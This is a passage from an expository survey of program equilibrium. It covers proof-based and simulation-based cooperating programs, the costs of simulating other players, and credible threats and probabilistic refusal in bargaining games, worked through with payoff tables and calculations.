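1. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if not p, then q".
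2. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. So "if not p, then q" is true whenever p is.
3. A short proof of p therefore gives a slightly longer proof of "if not p, then q", which makes DIMCID defect. So p is true if it has a short proof.
4. By the bounded form of Löb's theorem, p is true, whatever the opponent does.

DIMCID was meant to defect only against opponents that would exploit it, but it behaves just like DefectBot. It follows that DupocBot and DIMCID both defect when they play each other, which answers another of the open problems.

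### Proving that a search will fail

The outcomes of some pairings are still unknown, including an important case involving PrudentBot. Critch and colleagues asked whether PrudentBot could work with a limited budget. Duclaux and colleagues define a version that uses the same budget k for both tests, and show that with a large k it defects against CooperateBot as intended. But they could not determine whether it cooperates with DupocBot or even with its own copy.

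The second test, in which PrudentBot has to prove within k symbols that its opponent defects against DefectBot, is the difficult one. DupocBot defects against DefectBot because its own search of up to k symbols fails. That search covers only finitely many texts, so S can always prove that it failed, but the proof may be longer than k symbols.

In some cases the proof must be longer than the program's search limit. One example is a program that searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, the program would cooperate, and S would have proved something false. So no such proof exists, and the program defects. The statement "this program defects against its own copy" is therefore true but has no proof within k symbols, even though it follows directly from the failure of the search.

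Whether PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copy depends on how many symbols S needs to prove that no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that this takes at least n^ε symbols for some positive ε. According to Duclaux and colleagues, nobody knows whether a proof of about n symbols exists. PrudentBot cooperates with both if the proofs it needs fit within its budget, and otherwise defects against both. The unlimited version solved this problem by using PA+1, but with budgets the only substitute for a stronger system is a larger budget. Giving the second test a larger budget than the first might help, though the version Duclaux and colleagues analysed doesn't do this.

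Until someone settles the matter, DupocBot is the safer choice for a committer with limited computing power. It doesn't exploit unconditional cooperators, but it is certain to cooperate with its own copies once its budget is large enough.

### Checking the results by computer

Arguments like these are easy to get wrong, as the exercise about DIMCID shows. Duclaux and colleagues therefore wrote their results in Lean 4, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. An earlier Lean library covered the programs of Barasz and colleagues, but without limits on proof length. Duclaux and colleagues believe theirs is the first to include them.

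It has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Language models wrote most of the code over about two months, but this doesn't make the proofs less reliable, because the kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it. More than half of the lines concern Critch and colleagues' assumption that S can confirm a proof of length n with another proof whose length is proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and show that it is enough for the bounded form of Löb's theorem.

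The theorems add no axioms to Lean's three standard ones, but readers must still trust the kernel, an existing library of mathematical logic, and ten definitions that fix, for example, what counts as a program, how to measure a proof and what it means to play an action. The kernel can't check whether these definitions express what the authors intended. Some results are also conditional. Duclaux and colleagues settle 69 of the 78 pairings among 12 programs, including each program against its own copy. The other nine depend on the open question about proof length, and for these they prove what happens under each possible answer.

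They also used the results to simulate evolution in a large population of eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. The programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and those with above-average payoffs become more common. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. CooperateBot usually survived too, since it does as well as DupocBot once the defectors are gone.

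The share of populations that reached full cooperation fell slightly, to 97.5%, after the addition of two programs, one that defects only against DupocBot and one that defects only against CupodBot. Assuming the other answer to the open question about proof length gave 95.9%. These numbers also depend on which programs were included, and PrudentBot was not among them. Critch and colleagues had suggested that PrudentBot might drive out the unconditional cooperators, which would make it harder for DefectBot to survive.

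### Other games

Duclaux and colleagues work only with the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the argument for two FairBots doesn't use payoffs, so it applies to other games too. We can choose a target outcome, in which the committer plays c\* and the responder plays r\*, and a fallback action for each player, c₀ and r₀. Each program plays its target action if it can prove that the other will play its own target action, and otherwise plays its fallback. By Löb's theorem, the two programs reach the target.

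They form a program equilibrium if, with u for the committer's payoff and v for the responder's,

u(c\*, r\*) ≥ max over c of u(c, r₀), and v(c\*, r\*) ≥ max over r of v(c₀, r).

A player who submits a different program still gets the target payoff if that program provably plays its part. Otherwise, the player faces the other side's fallback. The table applies this test to five of the earlier games.

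| Game | Target | Fallbacks | Target payoffs | Most each can get against the other's fallback | Payoffs if both searches fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both cooperate | Both defect | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Stag Hunt | Both hunt stag | Both hunt hare | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Chicken | Both swerve | Both go straight | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Combined Game | x and a | y and b | 3, 3 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
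| Threat Game | Left and bottom | Right and top | 3, 1 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

The method works in the first four games but is riskier in Chicken. When a program finds no proof in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it falls back on defecting, which is the best reply anyway. The fallback in Chicken is a threat, so both drivers crash if the budgets are too small to find a proof.

Relying on proof fails in the Threat Game because the committer's best rule, to answer bottom with left and top with right, depends on seeing the responder's move. A program that relies on proof can't distinguish a responder that plays top from one that plays bottom but can't be proved to. So the responder could submit a program that plays bottom unless PA contains a contradiction. This program does play bottom, but PA can't prove that it does. The committer's program therefore defaults to right, and the responder gets 3 instead of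 1.

A different fallback doesn't help. If the committer falls back to left, the responder plays top and gets 2. The responder can always secure 1½ on average by tossing a coin between top and bottom, because the committer can't tell from the responder's code how the coin will land. So no program equilibrium can hold the responder to 1. To do that, the committer needs to see the responder's move before it replies.

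The method also doesn't determine which outcome the programs should aim for. In Chicken, one player may submit a program written to get both players to swerve, while the other submits one written to go straight while its opponent swerves. Neither program finds the proof it needs, and if both fall back to going straight, they crash. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that programs like FairBot turn other games into coordination or bargaining problems without showing how to solve them. They expect more trouble when three players must agree on how to divide a prize.

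Extra actions cause difficulties even with two players. Critch and colleagues add a third action to the Prisoner's Dilemma, called encroaching, which is more tempting and more harmful than defecting. A sensible program might first look for a proof of mutual cooperation, then for a proof of mutual defection, and encroach only if it finds neither. But the second search matters only if the first has failed, so each program again has to reason about failed searches. Critch and colleagues leave open how to build such a program.

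The main obstacle for today's AI systems is that nobody can write useful proofs about what a large neural network will do. Duclaux and colleagues say much work remains before the theory applies to language models, and they hope research into the models' internal workings will help. To use the method now, an agent would have to put its promise in a small, separate piece of ordinary code that controls its final action. It could also run its opponent's program instead of proving things about it, but two programs that simply run each other would never finish.

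## Writing a program that cooperates by simulation

A program can also predict its opponent by running it. Suppose the committer's program runs the responder's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the resulting action. This works if the responder's program is CooperateBot or DefectBot, which return an action immediately. But if both players submit such a program, the first starts a copy of the second, which starts a copy of the first, and so on. No copy can finish before the one it has started, so neither program ever outputs an action.

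### A small chance of cooperating outright

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, breaks the loop with a program that follows two rules:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and copy its action.

He calls it the ε-grounded FairBot. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* writes it in a few lines of Python.

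When two copies meet, each call has a probability ε of ending the chain. The chance that the chain includes at least n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. Adding up these chances for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the average number of simulations:

(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + (1 − ε)³ + … = (1 − ε)/ε.

For small ε this is about 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, for example, the average is 9.

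The two copies always cooperate, even though each cooperates outright only a fraction ε of the time. The last copy in the chain cooperates outright, the copy that started it cooperates in response, and so on back to the beginning. Both players get 3. They can choose different values of ε, and one of them can choose zero.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Cooperating outright corresponds to the first round, and copying the simulated opponent corresponds to the later ones. Other strategies that look only at the opponent's last move translate into programs for a one-shot game in the same way.

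### What the opponent can gain

Let p be the probability that an opponent cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot. The FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains 3 if the other cooperates and gives up 1 by cooperating itself, so the opponent's average payoff is

1 + 3[ε + (1 − ε)p] − p = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

If ε is below 2/3, the opponent's payoff rises with p, so it does best by always cooperating, which gives it 3. At exactly 2/3 it gets 3 whatever it does, and above 2/3 it does best by defecting. Two ε-grounded FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium if neither ε is above 2/3 and at least one is above zero.

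The opponent can't arrange to cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, because its program receives the same input in both cases, namely the code of the ε-grounded FairBot.

An unconditional defector still gets some free cooperation. It receives 4 a fraction ε of the time and 1 otherwise, while the ε-grounded FairBot receives 0 or 1. A smaller ε reduces this loss but takes more computation:

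| ε | Average simulations against a copy | Payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.99 | 1.03 |

FairBot and DupocBot, which cooperate only after proving that the opponent will, don't have this weakness or need more time to make exploitation rarer. In the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the host Daniel Filan calls the long back-and-forth of simulations wasteful for this reason. Oesterheld largely agrees, but suggests that a compiler, which prepares code for a computer to run, could recognise another ε-grounded FairBot and skip the repeated calls.

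Simulation works better than proof when the opponent's code is too complex to prove anything about, because the ε-grounded FairBot only has to run the code. This makes simulation more practical against large neural networks. However, if the opponent never halts, neither will the simulation. The theory assumes that programs halt, or treats one that doesn't as a defector, but a real program would need a time limit.

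### Facing an unconditional cooperator

Like FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3 when it could get 4 by defecting. Oesterheld isn't sure this is a fault, because a skilled opponent might have a reason to submit CooperateBot. For example, the opponent could choose at random from a list of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on.

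A program that meets CooperateBot may then be inside a simulation run by the second program on the list. Defecting raises its payoff by 1 if the meeting is real. But if the second program is the real opponent, defecting in the simulation makes that program defect, which lowers the payoff by at least 2. If the opponent is equally likely to submit either program, defecting against CooperateBot therefore lowers the expected payoff.

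The case for exploitation is stronger when the opponent is an inanimate object or a badly written program. Oesterheld says a player could add a check for programs that never look at their opponent's code and defect against them, but he considers this a trick. Ideally, the player's program would test whether its opponent would still cooperate if the player's program defected. A program that searches for proofs can at least express this test as an "if" statement. With simulation, it's unclear what to run, because a version of the program that defects is a different program, and the opponent may treat it differently.

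### Meeting a program that searches for proofs

Two players might each choose a robust program but use different methods. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that the methods usually work together. Against DupocBot, the argument again uses Löb's theorem:

1. If there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, DupocBot finds it and cooperates.
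2. If DupocBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded FairBot, either outright or by copying.
3. So if there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, it does cooperate. PA can verify this from the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates. DupocBot therefore cooperates, and so does the ε-grounded FairBot.

CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem here. It looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate if CIMCIC does, and that implication follows directly from the rules of the ε-grounded FairBot.

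PrudentBot needs a small change because it requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore defines a version that only requires the opponent to defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. This version cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε. For example, if ε is 0.1, θ must be at most 0.9.

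If θ meets this condition and ε is at most 2/3, any two of these four programs cooperate and form an equilibrium. CliqueBot is the exception, since it cooperates only with copies of itself. The note mostly leaves out proof budgets. In practice, an ε-grounded FairBot that simulates DupocBot has to run DupocBot's whole proof search, so it loses the advantage of not needing proofs.

### More than two players

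With three players, a program might try to simulate both of the others. If they do the same, the number of simulations can double at each level, faster than programs that choose outright, without simulating, can end them. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if each program chooses outright with probability ε below 1/2, the chance of ever halting is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 11% when ε is 0.1.

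In some games, a program only needs to simulate one other player, chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues give a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator adds 1 to everyone's payoff and each defector adds 2 to only its own. A player gains 1 by defecting but loses 1 for each other player that defects in response. If every program copies a randomly chosen player, cooperation is an equilibrium when ε is at most 1/3.

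This fails when a program has to choose which player to punish. In another of their games, players 2 and 3 can each give 3 to everyone or keep 8 for themselves. Player 1 can punish one of them by taking 3 from it and giving it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect, player 2 may have defected first or may be punishing player 3 for defecting, so player 1 can't tell from one simulation which of them to punish.

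The solution is to make all the simulations stop together. Each program receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and the first number below ε determines how many earlier rounds it imagines. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list starts 0.7, 0.4, 0.05. Two numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so the program imagines two earlier rounds:

1. For the first round, it runs every player's program with a list that starts at 0.05. They act immediately.
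2. For the second round, it runs them with a list that starts at 0.4. They first work out the round before, then act.
3. It looks at what everyone did in both rounds and chooses its own action.

The program can now determine which player defected first. The simulated programs can't detect how many numbers the program removed from the list, so they can't distinguish a simulated round from the real one.

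The number of calls still grows exponentially, but most repeat earlier calculations. If the programs store and reuse each result, the expected running time is finite and grows only polynomially with 1/ε, provided their rules for choosing an action are fast.

### With and without shared random numbers

If every player's program receives the same list, the programs all simulate the same repeated game. Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach together, including by coordinating their random choices, as long as each player gets strictly more than its floor.

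This takes more coordination than the original ε-grounded FairBot. The correspondence with a repeated game depends on everyone using the same ε and the same list, though programs with different values of ε still halt. The equilibrium strategies must also punish a player for using private random numbers, even if the player has a harmless reason, such as choosing a password.

Without a shared list of random numbers, each program uses its own in its simulations. The programs then simulate different games, and a defection may occur in one program's simulations but not in another's. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects can grab 14, leaving nothing for those who cooperate. Two pirates can stop this by both hiring lawyers, which gives everyone 9, but one lawyer can't stop a defector.

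Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, using a random number far enough down its list that it defects either in every round of an imagined game or in none. Each of the other two then detects the defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of each other and of whether the first pirate really defects. The first pirate gets 10¾ on average if they respond by hiring lawyers, and about 10.66 if they respond by defecting. Both are more than it would get by cooperating, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium.

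Cooper and colleagues prove that programs can't sustain full cooperation among the pirates if they use their opponents' code only to run simulations, have no shared random numbers, and don't punish others by refusing to halt. Simulation therefore can't achieve every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem shows is possible for programs that compare code directly.

The problem disappears when each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one for each player's action. Then it doesn't matter whether the punishments happen together, and the programs can sustain any payoffs that the players can reach by independent choices and that are above their floors. The running Prisoner's Dilemma and the game in which player 1 has to punish the right player both have this form. In the second game, a player gains 5 by defecting and loses 6 if both others detect it. Each detects it with probability at least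 1 − ε, so defecting lowers the player's expected payoff if ε is below 1/6.

Programs can sometimes do better if only one of them simulates. In a game from the same paper, an investor can keep $3 or send it to a recipient, who receives $6. The recipient can return $4 and keep $2, or keep everything. If the investor runs the recipient's program once and invests only if it is fair, a recipient that is greedy with probability g gets, on average,

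(1 − g)(2 + 4g).

With g at 1/4 this is 2.25, so the recipient does better by being greedy occasionally than by always being fair, which gives 2. But if the investor runs the program twice with independent random numbers, and invests only if it is fair both times, the recipient gets (1 − g)²(2 + 4g). This is never above 2, so the recipient may as well submit a program that is always fair. Such a program doesn't simulate anyone, so running it twice creates no loop.

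### When simulation has a price

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate the other, and must give up some of its payoff to do so. The simulator learns the other player's action exactly and then plays its best response. The simulated player can't detect the simulation, or at least can't react to it.

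In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage it. If she trusts the AI and it cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, it takes her savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. If she can't simulate the AI, she walks away because she expects it to defect.

Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI. She still walks away in one equilibrium, but there is a better one, in which each side randomizes so that the other has no reason to change:

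- The AI defects with probability 7%. Trusting it blindly then costs Alice an average of $7,000 in lost savings, the same as the price of simulation.
- Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. A defecting AI gets $150,000 one time in six, or $25,000 on average, the same as from cooperating.

The company expects $25,000. Alice expects 93% of $25,000 minus $7,000, or $16,250. Both do better than if she walks away.

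In this equilibrium, Alice still simulates with probability 5/6 when simulation gets cheaper, because that probability makes the company indifferent, but the AI defects less often. If the price falls to $1,000, the AI defects only 1% of the time. If simulation costs more than $20,000, Alice would rather walk away.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) proves that simulation can help both players in a broad class of games, if the payoffs have no coincidental ties. In these games, both players would do better than in any equilibrium if the simulated player could credibly commit to a single action. The earlier sale of goods of uncertain quality, in which each side gets 1 without a commitment, is a similar case. If the buyer can pay 0.1 to simulate the seller, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer gets 2.7 and the seller gets 3.

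In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a simulator that always gives its best reply defects whatever it learns, so being able to simulate changes nothing. The ε-grounded FairBot makes cooperation worthwhile because its owner has bound it to copy the other player's action.

Being able to simulate can also hurt the simulator. In the first game of the section on payoffs, a responder that always simulates first lets the committer bind itself to bottom. This raises the committer's payoff from 1 to 2 but cuts the responder's from 3 to 1. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit.

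Kovařík and colleagues also show that simulation can hurt both players if their cooperation depends on the simulated player keeping something private. Suppose a customer can either open a bank account protected by one of two codes or stay away, in which case the customer and the bank both get 0. If the customer opens an account and the bank is honest, both get 2. If the bank tries to steal, a correct guess of the code gives the bank 5 and the customer −5, while a wrong guess gives the bank −5 and the customer 0. When the customer picks the code at random, stealing earns the bank 0 on average, which is less than the 2 it gets from honesty, so it stays honest.

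But if the bank can simulate the customer by giving up 0.3 of its payoff, it can learn the code and get 4.7 by stealing. In the resulting equilibrium, the customer opens an account only one time in ten and gets 0 on average, and the bank gets only 0.2. Both would be better off if simulation reduced the bank's payoff by more than 3, because the bank would then have no reason to simulate. Making an agent easier to simulate can therefore destroy cooperation as well as create it. In some games, the best outcome for both players requires that simulation reduce the simulator's payoff, but not by so much that it never simulates.

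## Making a threat credible, and answering one

In the Threat Game, the committer gets 2 if it makes no commitment and 3 if it can get the responder to play bottom. The program that achieves this has two lines:

1. If the responder plays bottom, play left.
2. Otherwise, play right.

The committer needs to bind itself only to the second line. If the threat works, the responder plays bottom and the second line never runs, so it doesn't lower the committer's payoff.

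This program has to see the responder's move. If both players move at once, relying on proof fails, because the responder can play bottom in a way that nobody can prove. Running the responder's program once and replying to the simulated move doesn't work either. The responder can play bottom with probability 5/8 and top otherwise, drawing new random numbers on each run, so the simulated move is independent of the real one. The responder then gets about 1.56 on average instead of 1, and the committer gets about 1.88, less than it would have got without a threat.

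### What it costs when responders ignore the threat

Some responders will play top despite the threat, perhaps because they haven't read the program, don't believe it, or can't change course. The committer gets 0 instead of 2 by punishing them, so it might want to add a line that spares them. But a responder would then get 2 by ignoring the threat and only 1 by giving in. Any responder that could make itself ignore threats would do so, and the threat would stop working.

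Suppose a share d of responders ignores the threat, and the committer can't tell in advance which ones they are. Since the threat pays only if more than 2/3 of responders comply, d must be below 1/3. If one responder in ten ignores the threat, the committer averages 2.7, but if half of them do, it averages 1.5. In general, if a threat gains the committer g when it works and loses it ℓ when it fails, compared with making no threat, it pays when

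d < g / (g + ℓ).

If more than a third of responders refused, no threat would be worth making and everyone would get 2. But once a committer has bound itself, the responder facing it gets 1 by giving in and 0 by refusing, so each responder would rather others did the refusing.

According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, carrying out a threat also makes the threatener's future threats more credible and may earn it fear or respect, as in the mafia, while backing down does the opposite. In most cases, according to the essay, what carrying out a threat signals to others will probably still hurt the threatener, though this is far from clear.

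### The Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma

A new way to hurt the other player can change which commitment a game rewards. The forum post *Blackmail Nukes and the Prisoners Dilemma*, which credits the example to Yudkowsky, describes a baron and a countess playing a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. The baron commits first. His best rule is to copy her action, so both cooperate and get 3. If each player also has a nuclear bomb whose explosion would be infinitely bad for both, the baron does better by committing to defect if she cooperates and to set off his bomb if she does anything else. She then cooperates and gets 0, while he gets 5.

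Yudkowsky also describes a version with finite damage, in which both players get −100 if either uses the bomb. With the payoffs of the running Prisoner's Dilemma, it looks like this:

| | Responder cooperates | Responder defects | Responder nukes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Committer cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | −100, −100 |
| **Committer defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | −100, −100 |
| **Committer nukes** | −100, −100 | −100, −100 | −100, −100 |

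The bomb lowers M, the most the responder can secure against the harshest replies, from 1 to −100, so the committer can now enforce the outcome that gives it 4 and the responder 0, which the algorithm for conditional commitments rejected earlier. The committer has to threaten to nuke the responder for defecting, but it no longer needs to promise anything, because defecting is already its best reply to cooperation.

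Here the committer can make the threat without seeing the responder's move. Its program defects if it can prove that the responder will cooperate, and nukes otherwise. A responder would get −100 if its cooperation couldn't be proved, so it has a strong reason to submit code that is easy to analyse.

The extortion is worth attempting only if almost every responder gives in. Suppose that responders who would defy the threat would accept the ordinary promise to cooperate, which gives the committer 3. Compared with the promise, the threat gains the committer 1 when it works and loses 103 when it fails, so it is better than the promise only if fewer than one responder in 104 defies it. A smaller bomb would be more useful. If it left both players with −1, the responder would still prefer to cooperate and get 0, and the threat would be worth making as long as fewer than one responder in five defied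 it.

### Does it make sense to nuke a rock?

The forum question *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”*, posted in May 2025, quotes Yudkowsky's argument that a rational responder should not give in. He compares the responder to a rock, meaning a player that does the same thing whatever the other player does. A rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, since it could behave like one. Nobody has a reason to threaten a rock that always defects, because it can't react. The committer makes the threat only because it predicts the responder will react by cooperating. An agent is therefore better off being unable to give in to threats, though it should still be able to move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Yudkowsky makes an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of making decisions.

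The questioner answers by describing such an opponent. If the committer spares rocks, its other victims can escape by turning themselves into rocks. It therefore nukes a rock occasionally to convince the others that surrender is their best option. A responder facing this committer is also facing a rock, and must choose between payoffs of 0 and −100.

Nuking a rock lowers the committer's payoff by 101, from 1 to −100. Each responder that keeps giving in raises the committer's payoff by 3, from the 1 of mutual defection to 4. Nuking a rock is therefore worthwhile only if it stops at least 34 other responders from turning into rocks, and they have to find out about it. In a single game that nobody else sees, it achieves nothing. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strong when threats are rare and private, but weaker against a committer that has many victims and a reputation to protect.

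### Blackmail and ordinary bargaining

The simplest defence is to refuse every threat. In the Threat Game, the responder can bind itself to play top whatever happens. A committer that sees this before binding itself expects 0 if it threatens and 2 if it doesn't, so it makes no threat and the responder gets 2 as well. But if the committer has already bound itself, or doesn't believe the refusal, the responder gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get by giving in. If the responder would otherwise always face the threat, refusing is better on average than giving in when it prevents more than half of the threats.

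Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could make its refusal to yield to threats credible by publicly giving itself a large penalty for yielding. They also discuss Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands a small payment and threatens an astronomically large harm. If the harm is large enough, paying can look worthwhile even to a victim who thinks the threat has only a one in a trillion chance of being real. The AI could protect itself by adding a desire for revenge against anyone who tries this, or by ceasing to care about the improbable events that such threats rely on.

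Any such rule still has to separate blackmail from hard bargaining and ordinary prices. Under the best-reply definition, a barista who withholds a latte until the customer pays isn't making a threat, because she does better by keeping the latte than by giving it away. In a law review article, Elhauge proposes a "contrived-threat test" for separating coercion from ordinary bargaining. One way to apply the test is to ask whether people would carry out the harm even if they couldn't use it as a threat. A bank would still repossess a house if the borrower stopped paying, but the committer would have no reason to nuke a defector.

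Neither test separates a demand for $80 out of $100 from a demand for $50. Once the other player has made an offer, a player bound to reject less than $80 would do better to accept $20, and a player bound to reject less than $50 would do better to accept $40. Even the barista might do better to accept $3 for a latte she has already made and that nobody else wants.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* looks instead at what giving in encourages others to do. Paying an extortionist gives others a reason to extort the victim too, whereas successful bargaining gives nobody a reason to do harm. This explains why many people feel that they shouldn't give in to threats. But a player who always accepts $20 also encourages others to demand $80, so the player still needs some idea of a fair share to know which demands to resist.

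### Refusing with a calculated probability

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky proposed that an agent could accept an unfair bargain if its opponent would get less from it than from a fair one. Suppose two programs that can read each other's code play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. One program will accept only a bargain in which it defects once while the other always cooperates, which gives it 14 and the other 9. Yudkowsky says the other should refuse, although 9 is more than 8, because otherwise anyone who could read its code would offer it only this bargain. But it could accept a bargain that gave it 10 and its opponent 11, because the opponent would still get less than the fair 12 and so would gain nothing by being unfair.

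The rule is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also gets less than its fair share. *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes this rule by giving each player its own set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

When no such bargain is available, the responder can get the same effect by refusing at random, as Yudkowsky later suggested. Suppose two players are dividing $10, the responder thinks $5 each is fair, and the committer demands $6. If the responder accepts slightly less than 5/6 of the time, the committer expects slightly less than the $5 it would have got from a fair split. The responder still gets about $3.33 on average, compared with nothing if it always refuses. If the committer demands $9, the responder accepts slightly less than 5/9 of the time.

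The same method works in a version of Chicken with a much worse crash:

| | Responder swerves | Responder goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Committer swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| **Committer goes straight** | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

The drivers could toss a fair coin to decide who swerves. Each would then get 5 half the time and −1 the other half, or 2 on average, which we can take as the fair value. If the committer instead binds itself to go straight and the responder swerves with probability p, the committer expects

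5p − 100(1 − p) = 105p − 100.

This is less than 2 if p is below 102/105, or about 97%. The responder therefore swerves just under 97% of the time, and the drivers crash the other 3% or so.

In general, let F be the committer's fair payoff, C its payoff if the responder complies and D its payoff if the responder refuses. The responder should comply with a probability just below

(F − D) / (C − D).

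The table applies this to four games. It uses a fair payoff of 3 in the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in the Threat Game, because both players get 2 there without a commitment. The last three columns give the responder's average payoff when it faces the threat.

| Game | F, C, D | Comply just under | Calculated refusal | Always comply | Always refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for $6 of $10 | 5, 6, 0 | 83.3% | 3.33 | 4 | 0 |
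| Chicken with a worse crash | 2, 5, −100 | 97.1% | −3.83 | −1 | −100 |
| Threat Game | 2, 3, 0 | 66.7% | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 4, −100 | 99.0% | −0.96 | 0 | −100 |

In the last two games, the responder refuses just over 1/3 and 1/104 of the time, respectively. The threats stop benefiting committers when the share of defiant responders exceeds these same fractions. Once threatened, a responder using this method does worse than one that always complies, so it gains only if the method deters committers from making threats.

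The less the committer loses by carrying out a threat, the more often the responder has to refuse. If the committer got 1.9 instead of 0 for punishing top in the Threat Game, the responder would have to refuse more than ten times out of eleven. The responder's own losses don't enter the formula, so the method is most dangerous when the committer would lose little by carrying out a threat but the responder would be badly hurt.

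### What the method needs

The method needs a fair point, and Yudkowsky assumed that one exists. Suppose the committer sincerely believes it deserves $6 out of $10, while the responder believes in an equal split. The responder will reject the $4 offer about one time in six, although neither is trying to exploit the other. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested giving each player what the other thinks it deserves. The committer would get $5 and the responder $4, with only $1 lost. But each player could then reduce the other's share at no cost to itself, and might use this to make new threats. With a small penalty for unfair claims, as in Yudkowsky's version, a player who reduced the other's share this way would also lose money.

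The players might also adjust their ideas of fairness when others keep rejecting their offers, but then an opponent could shift those ideas by being stubborn. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to expect advanced AIs to bargain in similar enough ways to agree on fair demands. He says existing proposals for dealing with incompatible demands are promising but still have problems with incentives and with making commitments credible.

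The responder also has to know the committer's payoffs. If the committer loses 10 in a crash instead of 100, the responder must swerve less than 80% of the time. If the responder still swerves 97% of the time, the committer expects about 4.6 from going straight, more than the fair payoff of 2. Yudkowsky adds that the calculation must include the other side's alternatives. A buyer who can get only half as many paperclips from one seller at an unfairly low price loses nothing if a seller next door will supply the other half at the same price.

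A second chance to bargain also causes problems. Suppose the responder accepts a demand for $9 with probability 5/9, and the committer could offer an equal split after a rejection. If the responder would accept that second offer, the committer expects 9 × 5/9 + 5 × 4/9, or about $7.22, which is more than the $5 it would get by offering an equal split at the start. The responder therefore has to choose its probabilities for the whole negotiation. However, a rule against reconsidering would also block new offers that the committer makes for honest reasons.

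The responder's refusal to swerve also has to be credible. If the random draw tells it to go straight, swerving would still give it −1 instead of −100, so its refusal is a threat and needs binding, just as the committer's did. The committer also has to know the probability in advance and trust that the responder can't rig or repeat the draw. A program could meet these conditions by publishing its rule and using a source of random numbers that neither player controls.

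A commenter in *Probabilistic Negotiation* notes that the usual ultimatum experiment has none of this, because the players meet once, can't communicate and know little about each other. The commenter also says that a rational opponent won't offer more to someone using this method than to someone with a fixed minimum, and that an overoptimistic one may make a low offer and hope to get lucky. This is true, but when someone does make a low offer, the method has the advantage of losing fewer deals than a fixed minimum would.

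Even if everything works, the responder in this version of Chicken crashes about once in every 35 threats. That may be acceptable if the policy prevents nearly all threats, but not if many drivers ignore it. The responder also has to see the demand clearly. *Unobserved Offers Bargaining* compares territorial and political disputes to ultimatum games in which rejecting a claim destroys some of what is at stake. If the responder can't see how much the other side has taken, it can't match its probability of refusing to the size of the claim.

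### The $9 rock

*LDT and everything else can be irrational* uses a rock to argue that no way of making decisions is best in every game. LDT stands for logical decision theory, a family that includes updateless and functional decision theory. In its example game, two players each name a positive whole number of dollars. If the numbers total $10 or less, each player gets the amount it named. Otherwise, both get nothing.

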